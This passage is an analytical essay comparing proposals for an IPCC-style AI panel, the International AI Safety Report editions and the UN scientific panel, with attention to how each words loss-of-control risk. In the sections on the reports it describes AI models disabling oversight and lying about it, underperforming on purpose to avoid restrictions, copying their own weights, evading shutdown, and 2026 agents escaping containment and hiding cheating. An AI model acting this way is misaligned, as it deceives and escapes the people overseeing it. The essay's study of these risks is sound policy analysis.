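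The argument about the conflicts is persuasive, but the split would not remove them. The frankest account of loss of control would come in the report that governments had not signed, while the one they signed would be slower, broader and probably milder. A minister who wanted to ignore the first could cite the second. Pouget and colleagues expected any reasonable UN process to give great weight to a fair and compelling independent report, but warned that if the UN relied on it too heavily, some states would feel excluded and reject the result. The split would at least let readers see what the scientists had concluded before any delegate asked for changes. If only one process were possible, Pouget and colleagues thought a UN-led scientific report would probably be the most viable.

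### A single UN panel, with and without governments

A month later, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI recommended a scientist-led panel under the UN, quite close to the one Pouget and colleagues had warned against. Its report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), proposes 30 to 50 unpaid experts, some nominated by states and some self-nominated, who would reach their conclusions independently. They would write a yearly survey of capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties, quarterly digests on how AI could help poorer countries develop, and extra reports when new risks emerged. The advisory body listed the IPCC among its precedents but thought none of them should be copied directly.

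*Governing AI for Humanity*, the 2024 final report of the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, called for a broad assessment that would include studies of health care, energy, farming and jobs, and would use human rights law to help identify which risks mattered. The body's main worry was exclusion, as it counted 118 countries that had joined none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN. On such a panel, specialists in catastrophic risk would have to compete for space with people whose governments had more immediate concerns.

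In April 2025, Morse and colleagues proposed a body meant to restore a role for governments while avoiding the IPCC's delays. The UN General Assembly would elect a council of 40 states, which would approve a list of 15 to 20 experts drawn up by the Secretary-General. The council could amend the experts' report by a two-thirds vote, an arrangement meant to balance rigour with legitimacy. Four working groups would cover capabilities and risks (including loss of control), effects on society and the economy, access to AI, and development.

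Changing the experts' wording would take a two-thirds vote, or 27 of the council's 40 states, so a single government could not hold up a sentence as it can at the IPCC. But 27 states could overrule the experts outright, while IPCC authors can refuse a change that the science does not support. The finished report would also need a two-thirds vote, so 14 states could block it. The working groups offer some protection, because they would publish reports every six months without a council vote, and anyone could compare those with the final text.

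Morse and colleagues also asked the experts to include every credible position on a question. This would make a common report easier to write, and it suits loss of control, a subject on which researchers are divided. Somebody would still have to decide which positions were credible. Robert Trager, one of the three authors, had also worked on the papers by Ho and by Pouget, so the differences between these plans are not simply a dispute between rival camps.

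Governments did not adopt the state council. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* notes that they could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague resolution, whereas the IPCC has a plenary of all its member states to set its rules. In October 2025, *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* proposed that NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, build consensus among researchers without governments, starting with pilots. According to the paper, AI researchers had seldom needed a consensus before because little depended on one.

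| Proposal | Who chooses members | Who writes | Government approval | Scope | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Panel on AI, 2018 | Unspecified | Scientists, companies, civil society, governments | Unspecified | Broad | On members' request |
| Commission on Frontier AI (Ho and colleagues), 2023 | Open; states nominate if it follows the IPCC | Mainly scientists | Optional | Opportunities and risks of advanced AI | Unspecified |
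| International Panel on AI Safety (Suleyman and colleagues), 2023 | Unspecified | Computer scientists and researchers | None | Capabilities, safety and security | "Regularly" |
| UN process (Pouget and colleagues), 2024 | Unspecified | Scientists with officials | Yes, as at the IPCC | Broad | Several years |
| Independent report (Pouget and colleagues), 2024 | Unspecified | Independent academics | None | Risks of advanced AI | Yearly or faster |
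| UN advisory body, 2024 | Mix of state and self-nomination | 30–50 experts | None | Broad | Yearly, with quarterly digests |
| Morse and colleagues, 2025 | Secretary-General proposes, 40 states approve | 15–20 experts, four working groups | Yes, by two-thirds | Broad | Yearly |

People who wanted attention for the dangers of advanced AI made the proposals with the narrowest scope, while people who needed the support of many governments made broad ones. Hassabis did not propose a design that could be included in the table.

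### Speed and company secrets

Critics of the IPCC model most often say it is too slow. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, says the IPCC took nearly a decade to set up and two more years to publish its first report. When the article appeared in late 2024, some people in the AI industry expected human-level AI within three years.

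This is a strong objection to copying the IPCC's cycle but a weak one to having a panel. The International AI Safety Report published its interim edition about six months after the Bletchley summit, on a narrow subject and without asking governments to approve the text. The IPCC spends most of its time on writing and review, so a fast report has to be much smaller as well as free of government approval. Any yearly report on AI will be partly out of date by the time people read it, which is why both the UN advisers and Morse and colleagues provided for extra reports between editions.

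The problem of company data is harder to answer, because outsiders often cannot examine an unreleased AI model at all, whereas climate scientists can measure the atmosphere without an oil company's permission. According to the same article, companies produced 51 of the notable AI models of 2023 and universities produced 15. More than 70% of people finishing AI doctorates in 2022 went into industry, and under 20% stayed in academia, down from 42% in 2011.

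Suleyman and Schmidt replied that a trusted panel would create an expectation that companies share information, and that if they didn't, it could still collect whatever was public. Their later outline included protection for companies' intellectual property. Pouget and colleagues preferred that intermediaries, perhaps the AI safety institutes, receive confidential data and pass on summaries without the sensitive parts. They mentioned reporting requirements and legal protection for firms that disclose problems as ways to encourage accuracy. Morse and colleagues relied on regular meetings with an industry council. None of these proposals gave the panel itself the power to demand anything. Without legal backing, the panel would learn what companies chose to tell it, and the companies with the most worrying results would have the most reason to withhold them.

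### Would AI inherit climate politics?

Sceptics also point out that the IPCC did not bring about adequate action on climate change, even though it developed when governments were unusually willing to cooperate. An AI panel would start in a less cooperative period. This criticism expects too much of the IPCC, since an assessment body has no power over emissions. Pouget and colleagues claimed only that a shared scientific picture had been a precondition for progress on climate, and said that it did not guarantee cooperation. The IPCC has had more success in establishing its credibility. Many opponents of climate policy now accept its basic findings and argue about costs instead, because denying the findings would look unreasonable.

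Some also worry that an IPCC for AI would divide the public as climate change has, particularly in the United States. People who resent international experts might reject a warning because of who delivered it. Defenders of the model reply that the IPCC was a target of polarisation and did not cause it, and that the similar panel on biodiversity, founded in 2012, has provoked no such fight. The biodiversity comparison is weak, because few American voters care about biodiversity policy. Nobody can observe how climate politics would have developed without the IPCC, so its effect on polarisation remains uncertain. National assessments alongside the international one would reduce the risk somewhat, since a voter who distrusts the UN may still listen to scientists at home.

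Some distrust of the IPCC carried over to the proposed AI panel. Within days of the Financial Times article, Lewis (2023), in *AI hysteria is out of control*, called the IPCC a "debate-ender" that existed to shut out critics of climate catastrophism, and predicted that an AI panel would likewise shut out critics of the most frightening voices. An opinion piece for Fox News objected that no small group could grasp all the knowledge spread among engineers, users and entrepreneurs. That is an argument against central planning, which the proposed panel would not have done. Lewis's charge is more relevant. The IPCC's written rules count against it, because they require authors to report rival views that have significant scientific support, but an AI panel that chose only worried experts could still prove him right.

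Other critics fear instead that the panel would understate the risks. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports on a workshop whose participants noted that governments with an interest in low estimates had been able to pressure the IPCC, and that its reports had tended to understate the pace of climate change relative to the higher model projections. They expected an AI panel to face similar pressure from companies as well as governments.

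### The proposers' own interests

Suleyman, Amodei and Hassabis all led or had founded companies that built the systems the panel would assess. Lewis thought talk of an apocalypse benefited such people because it made governments depend on their expertise and could lead to licences for advanced AI that small competitors would struggle to obtain. He cited Politico's reporting that an organisation with ties to leading AI firms was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think-tanks.

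The texts give his suspicion some support, though not quite in the way he meant. Suleyman and Schmidt wanted an assessment before governments "charge head first into over-regulating", which suggests that they were at least as worried about hasty regulation as about companies moving too fast. The executives also limited the panel to safety and security, which excluded jobs, copyright and market power, where an unwelcome finding could have cost their firms money sooner. A company could gain from playing down present dangers as well as from exaggerating distant ones.

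The proposers' interests are a reason to look closely at who would run the panel, but they don't show whether the risk is real. Pouget and colleagues, who mostly worked at universities, think-tanks and research institutes, also recommended a dedicated report on advanced AI. The academics were stricter than the executives about who would run the panel. Morse and colleagues would have barred anyone with current ties to industry from the committee that writes the report, while Suleyman and his co-signatories asked for independence from "commercial bias" but proposed no rule to secure it.

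## How the International AI Safety Report is written and how it words disputed risks

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, days after Suleyman and his co-signatories published their outline, the countries present agreed with the EU and the UN to support a scientific report on the safety of advanced AI. They did so before anyone had settled the design of a panel, and without founding an organisation or writing a treaty. Britain commissioned Bengio to chair the work and lent him civil servants to run it, according to the UK government's notice about the project, *International AI Safety Report* (2024).

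### Three editions and two updates

The deadline for each edition of the report was a summit. The interim edition, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), had 75 contributors and came out in May 2024, in time for a summit in Seoul. The first full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), had 96 contributors and came out in January 2025, shortly before a summit in Paris. The second, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, had more than 100 contributors. It came out on 3 February 2026, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), the same month as a summit in India. Planning for the 2026 edition began in February 2025, so it took a year to produce, compared with more than four years for the IPCC's 2021 volume.

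Even so, AI advanced before the team could publish the first full edition. They finished writing it on 5 December 2024, and OpenAI then announced test results for a new model, o3, that were far better than any earlier model's. Bengio added a note under his own name, asking readers to bear in mind that AI had "gained capabilities since the report was written". He acknowledged that o3 had done well on one test that he and many other experts had until recently thought out of reach.

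In October 2025 Bengio began to issue short "Key Updates" between editions. The first, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, 2025), explained that AI could change significantly within months, "sometimes weeks". *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl) made the same case in the press. The second update, in November, covered risk management. According to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, the number of companies with risk management frameworks had more than doubled in a year, but it was uncertain how well the frameworks worked.

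The February 2026 edition appears to be the latest publication in the series. It uses research published before December 2025, so by December 2026 its evidence was at least a year old.

### Who writes the text and who can change it

As chair, Bengio has more power over the report than any single person has over an IPCC volume. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out its rules for the interim and first full editions, which let the chair choose the writers and make the final decision on scope and wording. The 2026 edition still gives him "ultimate responsibility", though it also states that the writing team "jointly had full discretion" over the content. These statements conflict only if the chair and the writers disagree, in which case the 2024 rules favour the chair.

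Under Bengio, the 2026 team had two lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, three chapter leads and 28 other writers, mostly from universities, think-tanks and research groups. Outside specialists read early drafts. The team then sent a combined draft to 24 senior advisers (including Hinton, Russell and the economist Daron Acemoglu), an advisory panel of government nominees, civil society groups, and 18 companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. The writers adopted the comments they thought appropriate.

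Governments give input through the advisory panel. For the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated one member. The United States had a nominee in July 2025 but was not among the 29 countries. The nominees' backgrounds vary. On the July 2025 list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, Brazil's nominee was a professor, France's was the official who coordinates national AI policy, and the American was a lawyer at the Department of Commerce.

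The panel helped shape the scope of the interim edition before commenting on a full draft. The 2024 rules require it to meet at least twice for each report. If the members cannot agree, Bengio decides, and members who still object may have their objections noted in a footnote or an appendix. Governments do not vote on or approve any of the text, and no delegate can delay a sentence, as Saudi Arabia, China and India did over the word "unequivocal" in 2021.

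This is quick and keeps diplomats away from the wording, but it also means no government has committed itself to the findings. According to the disclaimer in the 2026 edition, the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any contributor or any government that supported the work. A minister whose nominee commented on Bengio's draft can truthfully say that the government never agreed to it, which is harder to say of an IPCC summary that governments have approved.

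Britain has more influence on the report than other governments do, though not directly over its findings. Nine of the 14 people in the 2026 secretariat worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and the other five at Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal. Under the 2024 rules, the secretariat advises the chair on whom to appoint, collates the panel's comments and coordinates the resulting edits. The Crown owns the copyright. The UK AI Security Institute also supplies some of the evidence, including results from tests of the steps a model would need to take to copy itself to other computers. Bengio thanked the British government for agreeing that the scientists should have complete independence, and the procedure gives ministers no way to order a change. A reader who distrusts Britain's motives could still object that British officials handle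 every comment on the draft.

### Loss of control in three editions

All three editions have a section on loss of control, and the wording has changed each time.

| | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would happen | Society "can no longer meaningfully constrain" AI systems | "No clear path to regaining control" | Regaining control is "extremely costly or impossible" |
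| AI systems of the time | "Broad consensus" that they lack the capabilities | The same consensus, but "rudimentary" versions of some capabilities | "Early signs of relevant capabilities", at levels too low for loss of control |
| Expert opinion | Implausible, likely, or "low-likelihood" but severe | Implausible, likely, or "modest-likelihood" but severe | Implausible, or "sufficiently likely" to merit attention |
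| Main evidence | Mathematical models and a few case studies | Tests of OpenAI's o1 model | Laboratory experiments on many models |

A reader can follow the evidence behind the changes in the second row. In 2024 the case rested largely on mathematical models of an idealised agent that pursues a goal and plans well. Instrumental convergence leads such an agent to gather resources and resist being switched off. Bengio and his interim team noted as a weakness that most of these models assume the agent's goal is random, whereas developers have a good deal of influence over what a real system pursues. There was little empirical evidence. Chatbots shifted their stated opinions to please users, and a few systems had learned to mislead people because it helped them reach a goal, but the team thought such findings supported the theory only weakly. It called the likelihood of extreme failures "highly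 contentious" and added that scientists' opinions "cannot replace this research".

By January 2025 there were tests for abilities that could help an AI system undermine human control, and OpenAI ran or commissioned some before releasing o1. One outside group reported that o1 had the basic capabilities for simple "scheming", meaning that it could pursue a goal by evading oversight. Bengio's 2025 team described the overall advance as "modest". It asked separately whether future systems would have the abilities needed to undermine human control and whether they would use them. It judged that systems were unlikely to have these abilities within several years unless AI progressed extremely fast, in which case nobody could rule them out. This conditional answer is more useful to a minister than a list of opinions, because governments can monitor AI progress.

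The 2026 report draws on many more experiments. In one, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism, then made false statements about it when challenged. In other experiments, models did worse than usual on ability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. In at least one laboratory study, a model copied what it took to be its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to a new server. OpenAI's o3 wrote in its reasoning that its task might be a test.

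The *International AI Safety Report 2026* interprets these results cautiously. Researchers had set up the situations, and the models usually failed in basic ways or got caught. Agents at the time also lost track of long tasks. As a third condition for loss of control, the report adds that people must deploy a system where it can do serious damage, for example with access to power grids or cloud computing.

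Part of that assessment is now out of date. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* in September 2026, Bengio said that agents from leading companies had escaped their containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks on their own and altered their answers to hide cheating. These incidents do not amount to a permanent loss of control, but the 2026 report's description of rudimentary behaviour in specific laboratory settings would almost certainly have to change in a new edition.

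The third row of the table is harder to explain. Between May 2024 and January 2025, the middle group of experts went from seeing a "low-likelihood" risk to seeing a "modest-likelihood" one. The 2025 report cites no survey that found such a shift and does not mention the change. The 2026 report has two groups instead of three. The second combines experts who think loss of control is likely with those who think it is improbable but too severe to ignore, so it could include both someone who puts the risk at 2% and someone who puts it at 80%. The new wording makes the worried side look larger and more moderate. The 2026 report does explain, though, that the two groups disagree about how capable AI will become, how it will tend to behave and where people will deploy it.

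None of the three sections includes the number of experts who hold each view, although Grace and colleagues asked thousands of researchers a closely related question in 2023.

The report's description of the 2023 statement on extinction also changed. In the interim edition, Bengio's team noted that several hundred researchers had signed it, "though without explicitly referring to loss of control". Eight months later, the team wrote that loss of control "was among the concerns" that had led researchers to sign. This is probably true of many signatories, but the team offered no new evidence about their motives, and the second version gives more support than the first to people worried about loss of control.

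### Uncertainty without a scale

The series has no equivalent of the IPCC's calibrated language. Its reports don't assign fixed probability ranges to words like "likely" or "plausible", and they don't rate findings by evidence and agreement. They attribute opposing views to "some experts" and "others". The 2026 report also ends each section on a risk by listing the evidence gaps and the challenges for policymakers. This follows the 2024 rules, which call for a clear statement of where experts agree, and where and why they disagree.

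There is a good case for not giving a probability for loss of control. Mastrandrea and colleagues' rules would not allow one either, because nobody has high confidence in the underlying finding. A number would look more scientific than it was. The 2026 report does include numbers where forecasters have supplied them. For instance, experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected AI to use 7.4% of American electricity by the end of 2030 in their median scenario. The report also presents four OECD scenarios for AI progress, from stagnation to acceleration.

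But because the report does not rate evidence and agreement, readers cannot tell whether "some experts" means four people or half the field. They also cannot easily follow how a judgement changes from one edition to the next. When IPCC authors moved from "likely" to "very likely" in 2007, anyone could look up what had changed. The report's move from "low" to "modest" has no defined meaning, so readers cannot tell whether the team intended a change in judgement.

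Two sections of the 2026 edition show the difference. One covers AI-generated content in crime, such as fraud with cloned voices and sexual images made without the victim's consent. The report cites executives who transferred millions to fraudsters. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said that someone had generated intimate images of them without consent. In another study, listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time. The report still describes the statistics as poor, because most of the evidence comes from incident databases and victims are often too embarrassed to report a crime. Nobody doubts that the harm occurs, but its extent is uncertain.

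The International AI Safety Report concludes in its section on loss of control that there is "still insufficient evidence to reliably determine" whether today's capabilities and tendencies would grow into a real danger. More incident reports would help researchers assess fraud, but to assess loss of control they would also need to know whether a model's behaviour in a staged test predicts what a more capable model would do in the world. The evidence dilemma, the choice between acting on limited evidence and waiting too long, is most acute for loss of control.

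Yet the sections on loss of control and AI-generated crime are laid out alike. Both open with a box of key information, then cover evidence gaps, mitigations and challenges for policymakers. Loss of control gets about eight pages and AI-generated crime about five. The report warns that including a risk does not mean it is likely or severe, but the layout suggests that both deserve policymakers' attention. This probably adds more to the credibility of loss of control than any sentence in the section. It can also mislead someone who reads quickly. Rating the evidence and agreement for each risk, as the IPCC does, would distinguish the two in a few words.

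The boxes of key information sometimes state findings more firmly than the text below them. One box says "studies show" that 96% of deepfake videos online are pornographic, while the body of the section says "one study estimated" it. Another says models "now regularly identify" test prompts as tests, while the body says they are only "starting to reliably demonstrate" such awareness. These slips are small, but many officials will read only the boxes.

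### Scope and tone

The series has printed one dissent by name, from Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee and a senior official at the country's research funding agency. He found the interim edition too negative and worried that its language would make the outlook seem bleak whatever anyone did, so that policymakers would take less notice of it. He also asked for more on education, the information ecosystem and democratic processes, and called the neglect of human rights assessments "a significant omission". The later editions have no appendix of differing views, perhaps because the panel had no remaining objections or because its members preferred to raise them in private.

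A passage in the first full edition reads like an answer to him. In it, Bengio's team acknowledged that uncertainty about AI "can evoke fatalism" and insisted that people's choices would decide its future. But the series has moved away from the scope he wanted.

From the start, Bengio's team covered only general-purpose AI, systems that can do many kinds of tasks. This left out the narrower programs that sort job applicants or steer cars, as well as autonomous weapons. In its interim report, the team accepted that narrow systems could do serious harm, but it had little time and chose the kind of AI that was advancing fastest and that researchers understood least. The team also left out most of AI's benefits, which its 2025 report called "vast".

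In 2026 the writers narrowed the scope again, to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, saying they wanted to complement the UN Panel's broader work. This is close to the division of labour that Pouget and colleagues had recommended, and it avoids duplicated work. But the 2025 team had listed biased outputs and privacy violations among the well-established harms. Without them, disputed risks take up a larger share of the report, and sceptics will find it easier to dismiss the whole report as the work of people who were already worried.

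### Preprints and company evidence

Much of the evidence has not gone through peer review, which the 2024 rules allow because the field moves fast. The interim team instead listed criteria for a good source, including that its authors describe their methods, discuss objections in good faith and admit limitations. Most of the criteria are sensible, but one, that the work has been influential among scientists, is a poor test of a paper a few months old and may favour famous laboratories over careful ones.

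Company research is harder to handle because the firms know the most about their own models and have money at stake. For the interim edition, Bengio refused input from the private sector to avoid conflicts of interest, though his team still cited company papers. The team marks these with an asterisk in the references, along with any preprint where at least half the authors work for an AI company. From January 2025 onwards, companies also reviewed drafts.

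The o1 tests behind the 2025 report's wording on loss of control carry an asterisk, and the report itself warned that economic incentives could bias what companies find out about their own systems. That bias could exaggerate or understate the risk, since a company can gain from alarm as well as from reassurance. The 2026 report could draw on more tests by outsiders, including the UK AI Security Institute, which makes its account of the capabilities more credible than the 2025 report's. Outside testers still depend on companies for access to the models, and the interim report had noted that companies often do not give auditors enough access.

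### The chair and the sceptics

Bengio has publicly taken a side on AI risk. In his September 2026 speech he told the Security Council that it "faces an unprecedented threat", and that the companies building the most powerful systems had no convincing technical solutions. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), he also co-chairs the UN Panel. Someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated may fairly ask why a person with these views should choose the International AI Safety Report's writers and settle its wording.

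The report itself is the best answer to complaints about Bengio's opinions. The 2026 edition, published seven months before the speech, states that current systems "do not pose immediate loss of control risks" and includes the views of experts who think they never will. The speech differs in tone partly because of the incidents of 2026, but Bengio had been publicly worried for years before that edition and still approved a restrained text. Any computer scientist eminent enough to chair such a report would have opinions on the subject. The stronger complaint is that the procedure gives one person the last word. A second chair with different views would address that better than a disclaimer does.

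His team includes sceptics. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, has been a senior adviser to all three editions, and his colleague Sayash Kapoor helped write the last two. They are known for arguing that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will spread gradually, and they doubt the more dramatic accounts of superintelligence. On the other side, the senior advisers to the interim edition included Russell, who shares Hinton's worries, and Paul Christiano. People who disagree this much would not all have put their names to a report written to campaign for one side.

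Their names do not show that they agree with the section on loss of control, however, because the disclaimer means that no contributor necessarily endorses the text. The IPCC publishes reviewers' comments and writers' replies after each of its reports, but the published editions of the AI Safety Report include neither. If Narayanan objected to a sentence about extinction, readers cannot find out what he said or why Bengio kept the sentence.

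## How the UN scientific panel on AI is appointed and what it has concluded

On 26 August 2025, while Bengio's team was preparing the 2026 edition of its report, the UN General Assembly created the UN Panel through resolution 79/325. The panel covers the benefits of AI as well as its dangers. Governments vote on the panel's members, though not on Bengio's writers, and have no vote on the panel's findings.

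### Who sits on the panel and what it may study

Under the resolution, 40 experts serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, so none speaks for a government or an employer. They review existing research and publish one report a year, with shorter thematic briefs on pressing subjects. Their work must be "policy-relevant" without telling governments what to do. The annual report feeds into the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting first held in Geneva in July 2026. The next meeting is due in New York in May 2027, according to the UN's web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*.

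The Secretary-General drew up a list of 40 names after an open call for candidates, and the General Assembly approved it in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. Governments can still set the panel new tasks and question its co-chairs, who briefed the Assembly in June, according to a United Nations transcript. But they cannot change the text of the panel's findings, which a press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), describes as "not subject to UN review or approval". The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, coordinates a secretariat that handles logistics and helps with substance when the panel asks, but does not direct the science. This arrangement is close to what the UN's advisers recommended in 2024 and very different from the council of states that Morse and colleagues wanted.

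The United States and Paraguay cast the two votes against. The United States called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and competence. It said that AI governance was not for the UN to dictate, and that it would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. In 2018, American officials had similarly worried that the French-Canadian panel would lead to regulation. The objection would fit a regulator better, since this panel cannot dictate anything and no government can edit its reports. But the vote still weakens the panel's legitimacy in the United States, where it may matter most because American and Chinese companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models.

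The panel's 40 members come from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States. Eight members are from Africa. Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Developing countries complained that the early IPCC's scientists came from elsewhere, but they could hardly make the same complaint about this panel.

Members still have interests even when they serve in a personal capacity. Joëlle Barral is an executive at Google DeepMind, according to *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026), an AFP story in the Ugandan newspaper New Vision. Morse and colleagues would have kept anyone in her position off the main expert committee. The UN made her a full member, which gives the panel some knowledge from inside a leading company but also makes it easier to criticize.

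The resolution also limits the panel to "the non-military domain", which leaves military AI to the states that created it. The panel therefore left autonomous weapons out of its first report, and it treats military misuse of chemistry and biology as outside its mandate. This is a large gap in its coverage of catastrophic risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists deployment where a system can do serious damage as one of the conditions for loss of control, and armed forces are an obvious place for such deployment.

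### What the first report says about losing control

The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after the vote. The report covers seven domains, including AI science, the economy, human rights and child safety (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). Its central warning is that safeguards cannot keep up with what AI can do.

The panel writes in its executive summary that this gap "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Its first examples are of people misusing AI for fraud, cyberattacks or work with biological agents. It also says that reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents (systems that plan and act towards a goal with little supervision) will follow instructions. Evidence is accumulating that some already violate instructions. In laboratory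 tests, AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Leading systems are also getting better at recognising when researchers are testing them and at producing misleading results.

The panel expects this to get worse. It writes that the risk of losing control of agents "grows significantly" as companies give them more freedom to act. Current oversight methods do not reliably catch models that behave well only when observed or that hide what they can do, so models can manipulate the tests. The panel also cites developers' increasing use of AI to write code and do AI research, which some forecasters expect to speed up progress. People might then have to control systems that could eventually outsmart them.

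Nearly all of these findings are about missing safeguards. The panel gives no estimate of how likely a disaster is, and the word "extinction" does not appear in its findings. A reader could accept every sentence and still agree with LeCun. The remark about guarantees is particularly weak evidence, since nobody can give a scientific guarantee for most complicated software, and people use it anyway. The lack of a guarantee is worrying only if there are also reasons to think a failure could be very large and hard to reverse, and the panel offers few such reasons.

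The panel's report also gives few sources. Its main passage on loss of control is one of nine items in the section on agents and has no references. Elsewhere, the panel cites a 2024 survey of AI deception for its statement that models have lied and cheated to avoid being shut down. Bengio's other team had spent about eight pages on loss of control five months earlier, and an official who wanted to know what the evidence was and how good it was would have to read those pages.

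### Consensus, dissent and the list of gaps

The UN Panel describes its mandate as documenting "international scientific consensus and disagreements". To gauge the consensus, readers have to rely on a disclaimer, in which the panel says the report represents "a broad consensus among its members", though no member is expected to endorse every point. The panel adds that the members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement"; "unilateral" is presumably a mistake for "unanimous".

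This commits the members to more than Bengio's other report does, since that report's disclaimer does not bind even its chair to the contents. But the consensus covers the document as a whole, so readers can't tell whether all 40 members accept the passage on loss of control or whether some disliked it and let it pass because it was short. Unlike IPCC authors, the panel doesn't rate its findings by evidence and agreement, so it presents a well-established result about deepfakes in the same way as a judgement about future agents.

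The panel does record disagreement well on some subjects. Its account of AI's economic effects ranges from estimates that AI will add under 1% to productivity over ten years to a scenario in which output rises about tenfold while wages fall sharply, and it gives the source of each figure. It also reports that experts in one large forecasting exercise disagreed mostly about how labour markets would absorb AI, and much less about how fast AI would advance. On elections, it notes that some experts attribute recent incidents to AI-enabled interference and that others dispute this.

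The UN Panel says nothing comparable about loss of control, although researchers disagree about it at least as deeply. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* had described two groups of experts and explained what divided them. The Panel cites that report several times but leaves out the two groups, so it did not do what its mandate asks on the most disputed risk in its remit.

The list of evidence gaps has the same omission. The panel names seven areas where it "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions":

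- whether productivity gains on single tasks will add up to gains for whole economies
- what AI will do to jobs
- how far AI helps non-state groups misuse chemistry and biology
- its environmental costs
- its global supply chain
- whether governance measures work in practice
- its long-run effects on individuals and societies

The panel's list of uncertain areas includes electricity use but not loss of control. The panel calls these "example areas", so it isn't claiming confidence about everything else. But someone who read only the list would wrongly conclude that the panel was less sure about electricity use than about whether people will keep control of AI.

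One possible explanation is that the panel thought of loss of control as an engineering problem. It writes elsewhere that keeping agents controllable as they become more capable is one of several "unsolved problems". That fairly describes the safeguards, but whether the lack of safeguards will end in catastrophe is a separate, scientific question. Bengio's other team had already judged the evidence on that question insufficient, and by that standard loss of control belonged near the top of the list.

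Haste probably explains some of this, and the panel did call the report preliminary. Gill made a stronger claim in a United Nations press release, saying that the realities the report described were now "independently verified, and impossible to set aside". But reviewing other people's research does not verify it, and governments often set such reports aside.

### The September brief

The panel's first thematic brief, about events that were only weeks old, is more careful. Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped their restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps, and the agents tried to conceal that they had cheated.

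The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI based its brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on disclosures by both companies, an independent investigation by the evaluation group METR, and wider research. It released the brief as an "advance unedited version" on 21 September, as world leaders arrived in New York for the General Assembly. The panel promises on the brief's web page to post updates and keep earlier versions available, so readers will be able to see what changes, which they usually can't with a press statement.

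Bengio said that researchers had long identified three conditions for loss of control: an AI system has a goal its developers did not intend, it is able to pursue that goal, and its surroundings let it do so. He believed all three had now been met "in a real system, not a laboratory". This matters because most earlier evidence came from situations that researchers had set up, and critics could say that a model told to achieve its goal at all costs had only followed instructions. OpenAI's tests were also artificial, but Hugging Face's systems were not part of them.

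The UN Panel separates what the incident shows from what might follow, and says it shows two problems. The "default interpretation and immediate lesson" is that people neglected basic cybersecurity and that safeguards have not kept pace with what AI can do. The panel considers the other problem graver: agents trained in today's ways may pursue aims that nobody gave them, break safety rules they are aware of and cover their tracks. Better security would deal with the first problem, but safeguards designed today might fail against agents that can understand them and plan around them.

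Any account of what might follow is inference. The panel examines how the same mechanisms could cause more serious trouble in more capable agents, but gives no probability or date. It does not predict a severe loss of control, nor does it take that uncertainty as a sign that AI systems will stay controllable. It argues that people's success in stopping this incident does not show that they could stop a worse one.

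This time the panel also records the disagreement it left out in July. The brief states that some experts consider outcomes such as human marginalisation or extinction plausible, that others dismiss them as highly unlikely, and that no reliable estimate of their likelihood exists. But "some" and "others" are as vague here as in Bengio's other report. The panel could have given ministers a better idea of how far experts disagree by citing the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues and explaining why it did not trust the figures.

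The brief also uses "loss of control" for any case where people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. By that definition, OpenAI arguably lost control of its agents for a time that summer, since it plainly failed to constrain them. The 2026 edition of Bengio's other report applies the term only where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The brief is internally consistent, because the panel reserves "severe" loss of control for the worse outcomes. Still, a newspaper could report that both bodies warn of "loss of control" without noticing that the panel's definition also covers serious security failures that fall short of the other report's threshold.

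Panel members differed in emphasis on the day they released the brief. At a UN event, Barral said that "investing in fear is not that helpful". *AI“末日论”被联合国专家驳斥* (陈, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, explains that she was responding to recent warnings by people who had left leading AI companies, one of whom had spoken of human extinction before 2030. Ressa complained that people had for too long treated AI risk either as the end of everything or as nothing to worry about, and said the truth was more complicated. Bengio distinguished between what scientists know and what they can reasonably infer from it, and said that experts still disagree about the inferences. None of these remarks contradicts the brief, but they suggest that a member can support it without sharing Bengio's level of alarm.

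### Does the panel let companies off?

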